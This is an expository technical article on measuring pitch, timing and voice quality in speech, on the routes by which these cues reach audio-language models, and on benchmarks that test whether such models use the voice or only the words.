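# Pitch, Timing and Tone as Inputs to Language Models: Where They Help and Where They Mislead

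## What the voice adds to the words

Speech carries information in how the words are said as well as in the words themselves. Suppose an interviewer asks two witnesses, "How old was the perpetrator?" One answers "Late sixties." at once, with the pitch falling at the end. The other waits two seconds and answers "Late sixties?" with the pitch rising. Without the punctuation, which a transcriber adds by ear, the two transcripts are identical, but most listeners would trust the first answer more. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, played people spontaneous answers to general-knowledge questions and found that listeners thought the speaker was less likely to know the answer when it came late or ended on a rise.

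A paralinguistic cue is anything in speech that carries information without being a word, such as tone, pace, a sigh or a pause. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech over stretches longer than a single sound. A sigh is paralinguistic but not prosodic, while the rise in pitch on "sixties" is both.

### Measuring the cues

Researchers usually measure these cues with openSMILE, an open-source program that turns a recording into a list of numbers. The standard list is GeMAPS, defined in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research* (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016). It has 62 features, and an extended version has 88. Before GeMAPS, laboratories computed features of the same name in different ways, and some lists had grown to more than 6,000 features, which made them hard to interpret. openSMILE computes most features every 10 milliseconds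 from a short window of sound, then summarises the whole clip with averages, measures of spread and, for pitch and loudness, percentiles and slopes.

Fundamental frequency (F0) is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz, and people hear it as pitch. A voice vibrating at 120 Hz also has energy at 240 Hz, 360 Hz and further multiples, and openSMILE uses this pattern to estimate F0. For each candidate frequency, it adds up the energy at up to fifteen multiples, giving less weight to the higher ones. The candidate with the largest total is the best guess. The program keeps up to six candidates per window and picks the most likely path through them over time, so that one bad window doesn't distort the pitch curve. In silence, or during a sound without vocal-fold vibration such as "s", it sets F0 to zero and marks the window as unvoiced.

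Intensity is the physical strength of the sound, in decibels. Because the ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, GeMAPS also estimates perceived loudness. It splits the sound into 26 frequency bands, weights each by the ear's sensitivity, takes the cube root of each and adds the results. Both measures depend on the speaker's distance from the microphone, so a change within one recording is more informative than the absolute level.

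GeMAPS estimates speech rate by counting voiced stretches per second and treating each as roughly one syllable. This gives the correct count of three for "late sixties", where unvoiced consonants separate the vowels, but a count of only one for "nearly nine", which also has three syllables but is voiced throughout.

Pause length has a similar weakness. GeMAPS averages the length of all unvoiced stretches, with no minimum, so the "s" in "sixties" enters the average along with a two-second silence. An "um" counts as speech because it is voiced. Measuring true pauses requires setting a minimum length or aligning the recording with its transcript.

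Time to first word is the delay between the end of the question and the start of the answer. GeMAPS doesn't measure it, because the program works on one clip and has no record of when the question ended. Researchers have to mark the two moments themselves or include the delay in the clip. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,344 statements from people who had watched a staged crime film. They included any hesitation before the first word by starting each clip where the interviewer's question or the witness's previous statement ended. If they had trimmed that silence, the software would have reported shorter pauses.

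The last group of measures concerns voice quality, meaning how steady or rough the voice sounds at a given pitch and loudness. Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next:

jitter = average of |T(n) − T(n−1)| ÷ average of T(n)

T(n) is the length of the nth vibration. If successive vibrations last 8.3, 8.4, 8.3 and 8.4 milliseconds, each differs from the one before by 0.1 milliseconds, the average length is 8.35, and jitter is about 1.2%. Shimmer is calculated the same way, using the height of each vibration's wave instead of its length. Both need the exact boundaries of every vibration, which the pitch method above does not supply, so openSMILE runs a second step that slides the waveform along itself to find where it repeats.

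All of this assumes a decent recording. Eyben and colleagues included only measures that software can extract reliably, without human correction, in clean acoustic conditions. Reviewing earlier work, they note that noise and echo make pitch and voice quality less useful relative to the broad shape of the sound spectrum. A phone call from a busy street is harder to analyze than most of the laboratory recordings.

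### Semitones and the speaker's own average

Hertz are a poor unit for comparing speakers. Say a man's pitch rises from 120 to 151 Hz at the end of an answer and a woman's rises from 200 to 252 Hz. The first rise is 31 Hz and the second 52 Hz, yet they sound about equally large, because hearing responds to the ratio between two frequencies more than to the difference. The semitone scale, the one that spaces the keys of a piano, turns equal ratios into equal steps:

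semitones = 12 × log2(f / f_ref)

A doubling of frequency is 12 semitones. The man's rise is 12 × log2(151/120), or 3.98 semitones, and the woman's is 12 × log2(252/200), or 4.00. The reference frequency f_ref only sets the zero point, so it cancels out of any rise or fall. GeMAPS uses 27.5 Hz, the lowest A on a piano, which puts 120 Hz at 25.5 semitones and 200 Hz at 34.3.

Semitones make the rises comparable but leave the levels apart. A single word at 151 Hz is high for this man and low for this woman. To correct for that, researchers subtract the speaker's own average and divide by the speaker's own standard deviation, a measure of how much that person's pitch usually varies:

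z = (value − speaker's mean) ÷ speaker's standard deviation

If a man's pitch averages 120 Hz and a woman's averages 200 Hz, each with a standard deviation of 2 semitones, a word at 151 Hz is 2.0 standard deviations above his average and 2.4 below hers. Standardising by speaker also works for loudness, rate and pauses, since some people always talk quietly or slowly. Eyben and colleagues did this in their main comparisons.

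Correcting for a speaker's average voice requires several utterances from the same person, so it doesn't work for a caller who says only two words. It also removes anything that stays constant, so a witness who is nervous throughout appears ordinary.

### What the cues are for

Speakers use pitch, loudness and timing for at least three purposes, and the same change in the voice can serve more than one of them.

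Some uses of pitch are grammatical. English yes-no questions mostly end in a rise. Hedberg, Sosa and Gorgulu (2014) describe this as so widely acknowledged that it is almost obvious, though they cite a corpus study that disputes it. Usually the word order also marks the question ("Are you coming?"). But an echo question such as "You're leaving already?" has the word order of a statement, so without a question mark, only the voice marks it as a question.

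The voice also adds emphasis, which the words only partly determine. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used audiobook recordings in which a program had sorted every word into three levels of emphasis by its pitch, energy and duration. The best model working from text alone matched 68.8% of the labels, and the best model working from the sound matched 84.7%. Giving each word its most common label, regardless of context, already matched 62.0%. When two people read the same passage, the labels for their readings agreed on only 63.8% of words, so a good part of the emphasis is the reader's choice. Because the labels come from the same signal that the speech model received, the gap between the two models measures what text leaves open about the sound, not how much of that matters to a listener.

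GeMAPS grew out of work on emotion, where the voice is a better guide to how worked up a speaker is than to whether the feeling is pleasant. Eyben and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of emotional speech and song. Using the 88-number set, the classifiers separated high from low arousal with 79.7% accuracy and positive from negative feeling with 66.4%, averaged over the two classes in each case. Guessing would give 50%. A set of 6,373 numbers did about as well, at 78.0% and 67.2%.

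Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, put a figure on what the voice adds beyond the words. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about some feature Y, such as whether a line is sarcastic, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after seeing a source X, then the information X gives about Y is

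MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The voice's contribution can be estimated by training one classifier on the transcript and another on the audio, then taking the difference between their results. For detecting sarcasm in 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, the voice added 0.20 bits out of a possible 1. For distinguishing ten emotions in podcast speech, it added 0.46 bits. In both cases the audio held more than ten times as much information as the transcript. For telling questions from other sentences, the audio held only 2.4 times as much, because word order already identifies many questions.

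The ratios make the voice look least useful for questions, but it added 0.38 bits there, more than it did for sarcasm. The ratio for questions is lower because the words alone already gave more of the information. The ratios for sarcasm and emotion are also probably too high for ordinary conversation. The classifiers saw each sentence without the ones before it, and the text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A stronger model given the whole conversation would get more from the words.

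Yadavalli and colleagues did not measure the third use, the epistemic one, which is how sure the speaker sounds, as in "Late sixties?" It is the hardest to isolate because it shares its cues with the other two. A final rise can turn a statement into a question, and it can also mark doubt. Goodhue's *Everything that rises must converge* points out that some speakers who end a statement on a rise are asking whether it is true, while others are asserting it and raising a second issue. The second witness might mean "late sixties, I think" or "late sixties, is that the sort of detail you need?" In perception experiments on short dialogue words, Lai's *What do you mean, you're uncertain?* (2010) found that rises reflected trouble fitting new information in, and did not signal a lack of credibility. An interviewer who takes every rise for doubt about the facts will sometimes underrate a witness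 who is sure of them.

### Speech as input to a language model

For most of their history, language models took in only text, so a speech recogniser had to transcribe a spoken question before the model could read it. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this approach is still a strong baseline for many tasks. But it fails where the task depends on something other than the words, such as the speaker's emotional state or the prosody that marks sarcasm, because an ordinary transcript records only the words.

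An audio-language model takes recorded speech or other sound as input, usually alongside text. Typically, an audio encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and a projector converts these into a form the language model can process. This design doesn't require the recording to be reduced to words first, so in principle pauses and rises in pitch can influence the model's answer.

A vocal cue, such as a two-second delay or a four-semitone rise, can affect a language model's output only if the vectors that reach the model still contain the cue and the model uses it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that every audio encoder it examined represented paralinguistic information strongly, but that this information often had no effect on the models' output.

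The third question is whether the cues are trustworthy. Suppose a model detects the rise and labels the second witness unsure. That witness may have been sure and merely polite, and a witness who is unsure may still have the age right. Gustafsson and colleagues found shorter pauses and louder speech in correct statements than in incorrect ones, but they studied 51 people in one Swedish laboratory, and a model will also be used with speakers whose pauses and loudness follow different patterns.

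## How pitch and timing reach a language model

A language model processes a sequence of vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. When the input is text, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Developers can add speech to this sequence in four ways. They can transcribe it, transcribe it and add measurements of the voice, turn the sound directly into vectors, or turn it into tokens from a separate vocabulary of sounds. This choice determines whether the second witness's two-second delay and rising pitch on "sixties" can reach the model.

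### A transcript alone

The simplest design uses a speech recogniser to transcribe speech for a text model. The model then receives information about the voice only through spelling and punctuation. In the transcripts, the two witnesses' answers could differ only by a question mark.

Whether a transcript has a question mark depends on the recogniser. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. They kept the punctuation and removed transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those with no commas. Whisper can therefore write "Late sixties?", but the question mark doesn't show whether the rise in pitch was slight or steep, or whether it came from doubt or politeness. Whisper can also infer a question mark from the wording alone, as in "Are you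 coming?"

Transcription can preserve some timing. Whisper can output a start and end time for each caption, rounded to the nearest 20 milliseconds. If the recording begins when the interviewer stops speaking, the start time of "Late sixties" gives the length of the delay. But the developer has to request these times and pass them to the language model, and they don't show pauses within a caption.

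A transcript preserves tone only where the words reveal it. *PROSODYLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels low and answers "I am feeling good" in an upset voice, which the transcript leaves out.

### A transcript with measurements

A developer can add back some of what the recogniser leaves out by using software to measure or classify the recording and putting the results in the prompt next to the words. The results can be numbers ("delay 2.0 s, final rise 4.0 semitones"), a tag ("hesitant") or a sentence ("The speaker paused and sounded unsure"). *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on emotional responses as mostly taking this approach, with a classifier predicting a label that the language model received along with the transcript or the speech.

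The language model receives only what someone decided to measure. Numbers preserve the size of the rise in pitch, while a tag replaces it with a classifier's guess. If the classifier tags the second witness as "unsure" when that witness was only asking whether this was the detail wanted, the language model has no recording to check the tag against. With numbers, the language model has to interpret the rise itself, and it needs more context to do that well. A final pitch of 151 Hz means little without the speaker's average, so the prompt has to include both.

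This route lets a person read exactly what the model received. A developer can also change the delay from 2.0 to 0.2 seconds, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes.

### Sound as continuous vectors

Most audio-language models with published designs skip the transcript and use an audio encoder and a projector. The encoder is often Whisper's, without the part that writes the transcript. The sound passes through these steps:

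1. **Waveform.** Software converts the recording to 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. Whisper works on segments of 30 seconds, or 480,000 numbers.
2. **Mel spectrogram.** The software takes a window of 25 milliseconds, calculates how much energy it contains in each of 80 frequency bands, takes the logarithm, moves 10 milliseconds forward and repeats. The mel scale imitates the ear, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The segment now consists of 3,000 frames. *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to recordings with several speakers, notes that later versions use 128 bands.
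3. **Convolution.** Two small filter layers combine each frame with its neighbours. The second layer moves two frames at a time, which leaves 1,500 positions, 20 milliseconds apart.
4. **Encoder layers.** A stack of Transformer layers, 32 in the large version, processes these positions. Each position can draw on every other position in the segment. The output is 1,500 vectors of 1,280 numbers.
5. **Pooling.** Many systems merge neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) merges them in pairs, so each vector stands for about 40 milliseconds.
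6. **Projector.** A small network converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for its text tokens. In Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model from Alibaba, the projector is a single linear layer that turns 1,280 numbers into 4,096.
7. **Language model.** The projected vectors take places in the input sequence as if they were tokens, and the model predicts its answer one token at a time.

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, write the whole chain as

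h = P(E(x))

where x is the sound, E the encoder, P the projector and h the sequence of vectors that the language model receives. Their projector does the pooling as well. It merges between two and eight neighbouring vectors, depending on the encoder, so that the language model receives between 6.25 and 12.5 vectors per second.

### How much time each vector covers

Every merging step makes the timing coarser. The table follows a 200-millisecond pause and the second witness's two-second delay through the pipeline.

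| Stage | Time per step | Steps in a 200 ms pause | Steps in a 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram frames | 10 ms | 20 | 200 |
| Whisper encoder vectors | 20 ms | 10 | 100 |
| After merging in pairs | 40 ms | 5 | 50 |
| After merging to 12.5 per second | 80 ms | 2.5 | 25 |
| After merging to 6.25 per second | 160 ms | 1.25 | 12.5 |

At the coarsest setting, a 200-millisecond pause may not fill even one vector. It can span the last 100 milliseconds of one and the first 100 of the next, so both mix speech with silence. The pause isn't necessarily lost, because it changes both vectors and the encoder's layers can carry traces of it into later ones. But its exact length is harder to recover than it was from ten vectors.

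At 25 vectors per second, a two-second delay becomes 50 vectors that all represent silence, and its length is conveyed mainly by how many there are. Qian and colleagues remark that language models are poor at counting. A voice system that sends audio only once it detects speech removes the delay before the encoder runs.

### How pitch gets through without a number for it

Software doesn't calculate F0 in any of these steps, but the spectrogram contains the same pattern of multiples that openSMILE uses to estimate it, visible as a stack of horizontal stripes. In Whisper's 80-band version, the bands below 1,000 Hz are about 37 Hz apart. When the first witness's voice is at 120 Hz, its stripes are therefore about three bands apart. When the second witness's voice has risen to 151 Hz, its stripes are about four bands apart and also higher in the spectrogram. Its fifth multiple, for example, is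 at 755 Hz instead of 600 Hz, a shift of about four bands.

Unlike openSMILE, an encoder has no fixed rule for finding F0, but its layers can learn to respond to the spacing of the stripes if that helps with the training task. The pitch information is then spread over many of the 1,280 numbers in each vector. Researchers look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. *Heard but Not Heeded* used Whisper's last encoder layer to identify which of seven speaking styles an actor had used, with about 83% accuracy against 14% for guessing. Style is broader than pitch, but it can't be identified from the words when every style uses the same sentences.

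The spectrogram preserves some cues better than others. A 25-millisecond window can't separate frequencies much less than 80 Hz apart, so the stripes of a very deep voice begin to merge. Loudness is preserved because Radford and colleagues scaled all recordings in the same way instead of adjusting each speaker to a common level. Jitter is preserved poorly because the spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but not when each vibration of the vocal folds began. At 120 Hz the window contains three vibrations, and a variation of 0.1 milliseconds from one to the next can only blur the stripes a little.

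Some designs give the language model separate vectors for the words and the voice. The model in *Dual Information Speech Language Models for Emotional Conversations* (2025) has two adapters, small networks between the encoder and the language model. One produces vectors for the words, and the other condenses the voice into a fixed number of vectors, however long the recording is. This fixed-length summary probably captures an overall mood better than a rise in pitch on one word, because it has to compress the course of the pitch.

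### GOAT-SLM, a model built to detect speaker traits

*GOAT-SLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these routes. The model, from China Telecom's research institute, has a small Whisper encoder, a projector and a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers wanted it to respond to a fixed list of traits: seven emotions, three age groups, seven languages or dialects, and four sounds (coughing, throat clearing, laughter and sneezing).

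The researchers first trained the language model on 115,000 text dialogues. Each question came with a written description of the voice, such as the speaker's age or mood. Some questions appeared several times with different descriptions and different answers, so the model had to take the description into account. The researchers then froze the language model and trained the projector on about 170,000 hours of speech, starting with the words alone.

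For each recording, the researchers then gave the language model the transcript with the traits written next to it, and saved its answer. They trained the encoder and projector until the recording alone led to the same answer. In effect, this trained the audio part to pick up the differences in voice that the written tags described. It had no such training for pitch, hesitation or confidence, which are not on the list of traits.

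The team tested GOAT-SLM on TELEVAL, a mostly Chinese benchmark from the same group, against seven open models from 2024 and 2025. When a question contained a cough or a similar sound, GOAT-SLM scored 40.9% for responding suitably, and the best of the others scored 9.2%. For adapting to the speaker's age it scored 72.1%, against 42.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On emotion it scored 45.3%, behind Kimi-Audio at 53.2%. When questions were asked in dialect, it was much better than the others at replying in the same dialect (50.7% against 18.9% for the next best) but worse than Qwen2.5-Omni at answering correctly (30.7% against 40.5%).

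The age result is the hardest to interpret. The voices were synthetic, and the researchers wrote questions that suited a child or an elderly person, so the words themselves gave clues to the speaker's age. Yang and colleagues similarly object that the emotion in GOAT-SLM's samples can be inferred from the content alone. Chen and colleagues say the text in their emotion test has no explicit emotional cues, but it could still have implicit ones. The coughing result is less open to this doubt because the team added the sounds to ordinary factual questions.

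### Speech as discrete tokens

The fourth route uses a program called a tokeniser, which cuts speech into short frames and replaces each with one or more entries, called tokens, from a fixed list. Developers add these tokens to the language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to predict them as it predicts words, so it can easily generate speech as well as take it in. The tokeniser behind GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese voice model, produces 12.5 tokens per second from Whisper's internal vectors. Mimi, the tokeniser of the French voice model Moshi, describes each frame with eight tokens, most of them for the sound and one for the meaning.

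A slightly higher pitch produces a slightly different continuous vector, but a discrete token either changes to another entry in the token list or stays the same. How much pitch information the tokens keep depends on what the list's designers wanted it to distinguish. The HyperCLOVA model uses both tokens and vectors, feeding the language model 25 discrete tokens per second alongside time-aligned continuous vectors.

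Qian and colleagues argue that common speech tokens are poor material for learning prosody, and they hypothesise two reasons. First, many tokenisers prioritise meaning and lose much of the prosody before the language model receives the tokens. Second, the tokens are abstract to a model that has learned from text, so it may use much of its capacity to work out which sounds correspond to which words.

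Their alternative, ProsodyLM, combines a transcript with measured features, but turns the features into tokens. Whisper transcribes each sentence. After the text comes a second passage that goes through the sentence again, word by word, with the length of the silence before each word and then five values:

- the average length of the word's sounds
- the range of its pitch, from the 5th to the 95th percentile
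- its median pitch
- the slope of the straight line that best fits its pitch
- its energy

Pitch is measured on a logarithmic scale, like semitones. The software cuts off extreme values, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and rounds each to one of 512 levels. For the second witness, the passage would show a long silence before "late" and a high slope value for "sixties".

The passage repeats each word before its five values, so the model doesn't have to count to match values with words. Each training sequence starts with the speaker's average pitch, as a baseline for the values that follow. Both details address problems that the other routes share.

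The researchers trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter text model from Meta, to predict the next token on 29,900 hours of audiobooks in this format. For comparison, they trained two more copies on the same audiobooks, one with Mimi tokens and one with GLM-4-Voice tokens in place of the prosody values. They did not explicitly train any of the three models on emotion or emphasis.

One test measured whether the model could tell which word a speaker had stressed. In the recordings, the same person read the same sentence with the stress on different words. The model completed a sentence such as "He emphasized ...", and the researchers compared the probability it gave a word when the speaker had stressed it with the probability when the speaker had not. This controls for the wording, which alone makes some words more likely. For example, a reader would expect the stress in "And that to me was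 so exhilarating" to fall on the last word.

Stress raised ProsodyLM's log-probability for the right word by 0.066, compared with 0.004 for the model using Mimi tokens and 0.007 for the one using GLM-4-Voice tokens. Even ProsodyLM's gain is small. It would lift a word's probability from 20% to about 21.4%, so the answer would usually still depend mainly on the wording. In a similar test with acted emotions, ProsodyLM's probability for the right emotion rose for all five emotions, most for sad and excited, while the other two models barely responded.

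The models differed most when continuing a conversation. Two characters spoke in contrasting voices, and the test was whether the contrast carried over into their next lines. The pitch difference in those lines was 47.9 Hz for ProsodyLM and under 2 Hz for the two other models. None of the models reliably carried over a contrast in loudness. ProsodyLM had an advantage because it had produced the example voices itself.

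These results show that explicit values are easier to learn from than common speech tokens, at least with one text model and 30,000 hours of audiobooks. The common tokens may still carry prosody. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Paralinguistics-Aware Speech-Empowered Large Language Models for Natural Conversation*, found prosody in speech tokens that mainly carry meaning, and built a conversational model on them. Both findings can hold if the prosody is in the tokens but a model needs more data or more specific training to use it.

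ProsodyLM also has the weaknesses of any list of measurements. Qian and colleagues note that its tokens can't capture changes in voice quality, so a trembling voice and a steady one with the same pitch and timing get the same prosody tokens. It also depends on accurate pitch measurement. During training, the researchers discarded any recording in which more than a fifth of the values were extreme or invalid, but a live system still has to handle a caller on a bad line.

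### What training rewards

An encoder's output has ample room for information about the voice. Whisper's encoder takes in a 30-second segment as 240,000 spectrogram values and outputs 1.92 million values. Pooling the output vectors in pairs still leaves 960,000. If pitch is missing from the vectors, the reason is not a lack of space but, more likely, what the network learned to keep.

Training for speech recognition gives an encoder little reason to keep tone. When two people say "late sixties" in different ways, the correct transcript is the same, so training rewards the encoder for treating the two recordings alike. The main exception is punctuation, which can depend on tone. Training doesn't force the encoder to erase the difference, which is why a probe could still find speaking style in Whisper. But a language model tuned on top of the encoder for tasks about content may gain little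 from using that information. Yang and colleagues attribute the fading of information about age, gender and emotion inside two audio-language models to this kind of tuning.

The text a speech model is trained to produce directly affects what it learns to predict from audio. Many of the internet transcripts used to train Whisper, for example, included the speaker's name. Early Whisper models therefore inserted plausible names that were almost always wrong, since 30 seconds of sound rarely reveal who is talking. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

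Training a model to speak could encourage it to attend to tone, because the right pitch and timing for a reply depend partly on how the other person spoke. *Heard but Not Heeded* offers some evidence. Qwen2-Audio and the 2025 model Qwen2.5-Omni have nearly the same encoder and type of language model, but only Qwen2.5-Omni learned to generate speech. When asked to describe the tone of recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the right style 53.7% of the time, compared with 19.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

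The order reversed in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026), which used synthetic clips whose words make a false claim about the voice. In one example, an elderly-sounding speaker claims to be a child. Qwen2.5-Omni was right about the voice in 8.0% of cases and Qwen2-Audio in 14.9%. Learning to speak may make a model more responsive to tone when the words are neutral without making it trust the voice over the words. The two models also differ in release date and training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of speech generation.

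Contrastive training pairs recordings with written descriptions. The encoder learns to give each recording a vector close to that of its own description and far from those of the other descriptions. It needs the tone to find the right match when the descriptions mention the voice ("an old man speaks angrily"), but not when they mention only the topic.

Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Audio Flamingo 2, which has a contrastive encoder, had the highest average score of their twelve models, 30.9% across ten tasks. The support for this is thin because the average depends heavily on one task. Audio Flamingo 2 scored 99% on recognising the speaker's gender and 0% on emotion. Without the gender task, its average falls to 23.3%, behind the 25.8% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

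Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of encoders. They kept the language model fixed, trained only the projector, and tested five encoders, including one trained to tag sounds and one trained to transcribe speech. The best encoder on each benchmark was the one whose earlier training had emphasised the skill being tested. They conclude that performance is limited by the information the encoder retains or by the language model's ability to use it, whichever is lower.

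The projector's training target also affects which features of the voice it passes on. Zhou and colleagues had the language model respond to a text description of each recording, then trained the projector so that the model would give the same response to the sound. For speech, the description consists of the transcript and notes on the voice. If the notes leave out a pause, the target response doesn't reflect it, so the projector isn't trained to pass it on.

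### What the makers of current voice models disclose

All the designs described so far come from published research or models with open weights. The makers of the leading commercial voice products disclose much less. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice model from March 2026, lists audio among the inputs and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), from August, does the same. Neither architecture section mentions an encoder, how much time one token covers, or pitch.

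According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*, Google says the model is better at detecting pitch and emotions. Fortin and Schaeff (2026) presented a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Live, to developers on 15 September in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* lists the newer model's limits as 128,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, but these limits don't show how much sound each token represents.

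The public description of OpenAI's ChatGPT covers its behaviour. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, reported in July that the new voice mode acknowledges users while they are speaking and slows down on request. Neither ability shows which route the sound takes, because the words alone convey a request to slow down and a separate speech detector could time the acknowledgements.

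Mistral's *Voxtral 3* describes a kit for building voice agents that combines transcription, emotionally adaptable speech synthesis, and access to tools. An agent built from those parts could answer in a warm voice even if its language model received only a transcript of the caller's words, so an expressive voice is not evidence that the caller's tone reached the model.

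## Tests that separate the voice from the words

Outsiders can't inspect most commercial voice models, but they can play them recordings and study the answers. If they play emotional speech and ask what the speaker feels, a model can often answer correctly from the words alone, because angry people tend to say angry things like "I'm furious".

A model takes a lexical shortcut when it answers a question about the voice from the words alone. It can do this even without a written transcript, because the encoder's vectors also carry the words.

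*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary emotion score is weak evidence that a model uses the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered questions about speech in which the words and the voice expressed the same emotion. It scored 38.8% from the transcript and 37.6% from the recording, so it did just as well without any sound.

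To test whether a model recognizes emotion from the voice, researchers have to control the words. They can choose sentences that don't hint at the emotion, write sentences that suggest the wrong one, or present the same sentence spoken in two ways and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Words that give no hint

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called LISTEN, with 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips that last 3.5 seconds on average. Each question offers between five and ten emotions. The questions fall into four conditions:

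- Neutral words (3,428 questions): actors read plain sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotions.
- Matched words (3,155 questions): the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- Mismatched words (381 questions): the speaker is being sarcastic, in clips from television shows.
- No words (975 questions): the clip contains only a laugh, a sigh or a similar sound.

Wherever there were words, the researchers tested the models with the transcript alone, the recording alone, and both together.

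A raw score on such questions is hard to interpret, because a model may favour certain answers whatever it receives. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated a separate baseline for each model, which they call the prediction-marginal baseline:

baseline = p(1) × q(1) + p(2) × q(2) + ... , with one term for each emotion

Here p(i) is the share of the model's answers that are emotion i, and q(i) is the share of questions whose correct answer is emotion i. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 60% of the time and "angry" 40% of the time, while 20% of the clips are neutral and 10% are angry. The baseline is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 16%. Randomly shuffling the model's answers among the questions would give that score on average. Only the part of the model's score above 16% is evidence that its answers depend on the clips.

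When a model received only the transcripts of the neutral sentences, the researchers counted "neutral" as the right answer every time, since nothing in "It's eleven o'clock" suggests an emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, but its baseline was also 96.6%, because shuffling a model's answers doesn't change its score when every question has the same right answer. A program that always printed "neutral" would have scored 100%, so we can't tell from the score whether Gemini read each sentence and found it neutral or said "neutral" by default.

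When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the recordings of the same sentences, its score fell to 34.9%. This lower score is the better evidence of skill because the baseline also fell, to 12.8%. The words did not indicate the emotion, so the 22-point difference must have come from the voice. With both the recording and the transcript, the model scored 41.7% against a baseline of 12.9%.

The table gives the scores of all five audio models from the recordings alone, with each model's baseline in brackets. All five date from 2025. The last row shows the score for always choosing the most common correct answer.

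| Model | Neutral words | Matched words | Mismatched words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% (12.8) | 37.6% (16.9) | 36.9% (22.5) | 15.7% (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% (10.7) | 30.7% (12.3) | 35.8% (15.5) | 18.0% (12.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% (10.9) | 36.6% (14.1) | 38.5% (29.5) | 22.7% (11.4) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% (11.3) | 42.4% (15.8) | 37.4% (26.7) | 21.0% (12.6) |
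| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% (11.5) | 36.0% (15.6) | 36.0% (31.0) | 22.7% (11.5) |
| Most common answer | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly transcribe speech and make little use of the voice. Their results for neutral words support a milder conclusion. Four of the five models scored well above both baselines, so they did use the voice, but they got at most about a third of the answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose "neutral" far too often for clips that plainly weren't.

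For sarcasm, no model working from the recording did better than always giving the most common answer. The models' answers clustered on "ridicule" and, to a lesser extent, "frustration", which suggests that they detected the clash between words and voice but couldn't identify the speaker's emotion. With only 381 questions, the differences between models mean little.

The models did worst when there were no words at all, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest on neutral sentences, came last. Again, always choosing the most common answer would have beaten every model. Some of these questions may be unanswerable, though, because a sigh on its own can express sadness, tiredness or relief, and the models didn't receive the surrounding conversation.

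Adding the transcript of a neutral sentence to the recording lowered the score of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the recording already contains the words. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. A developer who sends a model both a recording and its transcript, perhaps to guard against misheard words, may therefore be reducing the influence of the voice.

### Words that give a false hint

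A test can pair a voice with a neutral sentence, so that only the voice carries the information, or with a sentence that contradicts the voice, so that the model has to choose between them. VoxParadox, the benchmark of synthetic clips by Pang and colleagues mentioned in the last section, takes the second approach. It has 2,000 clips, 200 for each of ten tasks, such as judging age, emotion, pitch, intonation or the number of speakers.

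For each clip they had GPT-4o write the false claim, and then produced speech that contradicts it. The method depended on the task:

- For age and gender, they picked synthetic voices that the speech company ElevenLabs labels by age and gender.
- For pitch, loudness, speed and vocal range, they altered one clip to make a low and a high version, joined these to the original in random order, and asked for the order.
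- For intonation, they set the course of the pitch directly, so that a speaker might say "I am currently speaking with a rising tone" while the pitch falls.
- For emotion, they asked a speech generator for a particular delivery and discarded clips that a separate emotion classifier labelled differently.

They also ran every clip through Whisper and kept only those it transcribed without a single error.

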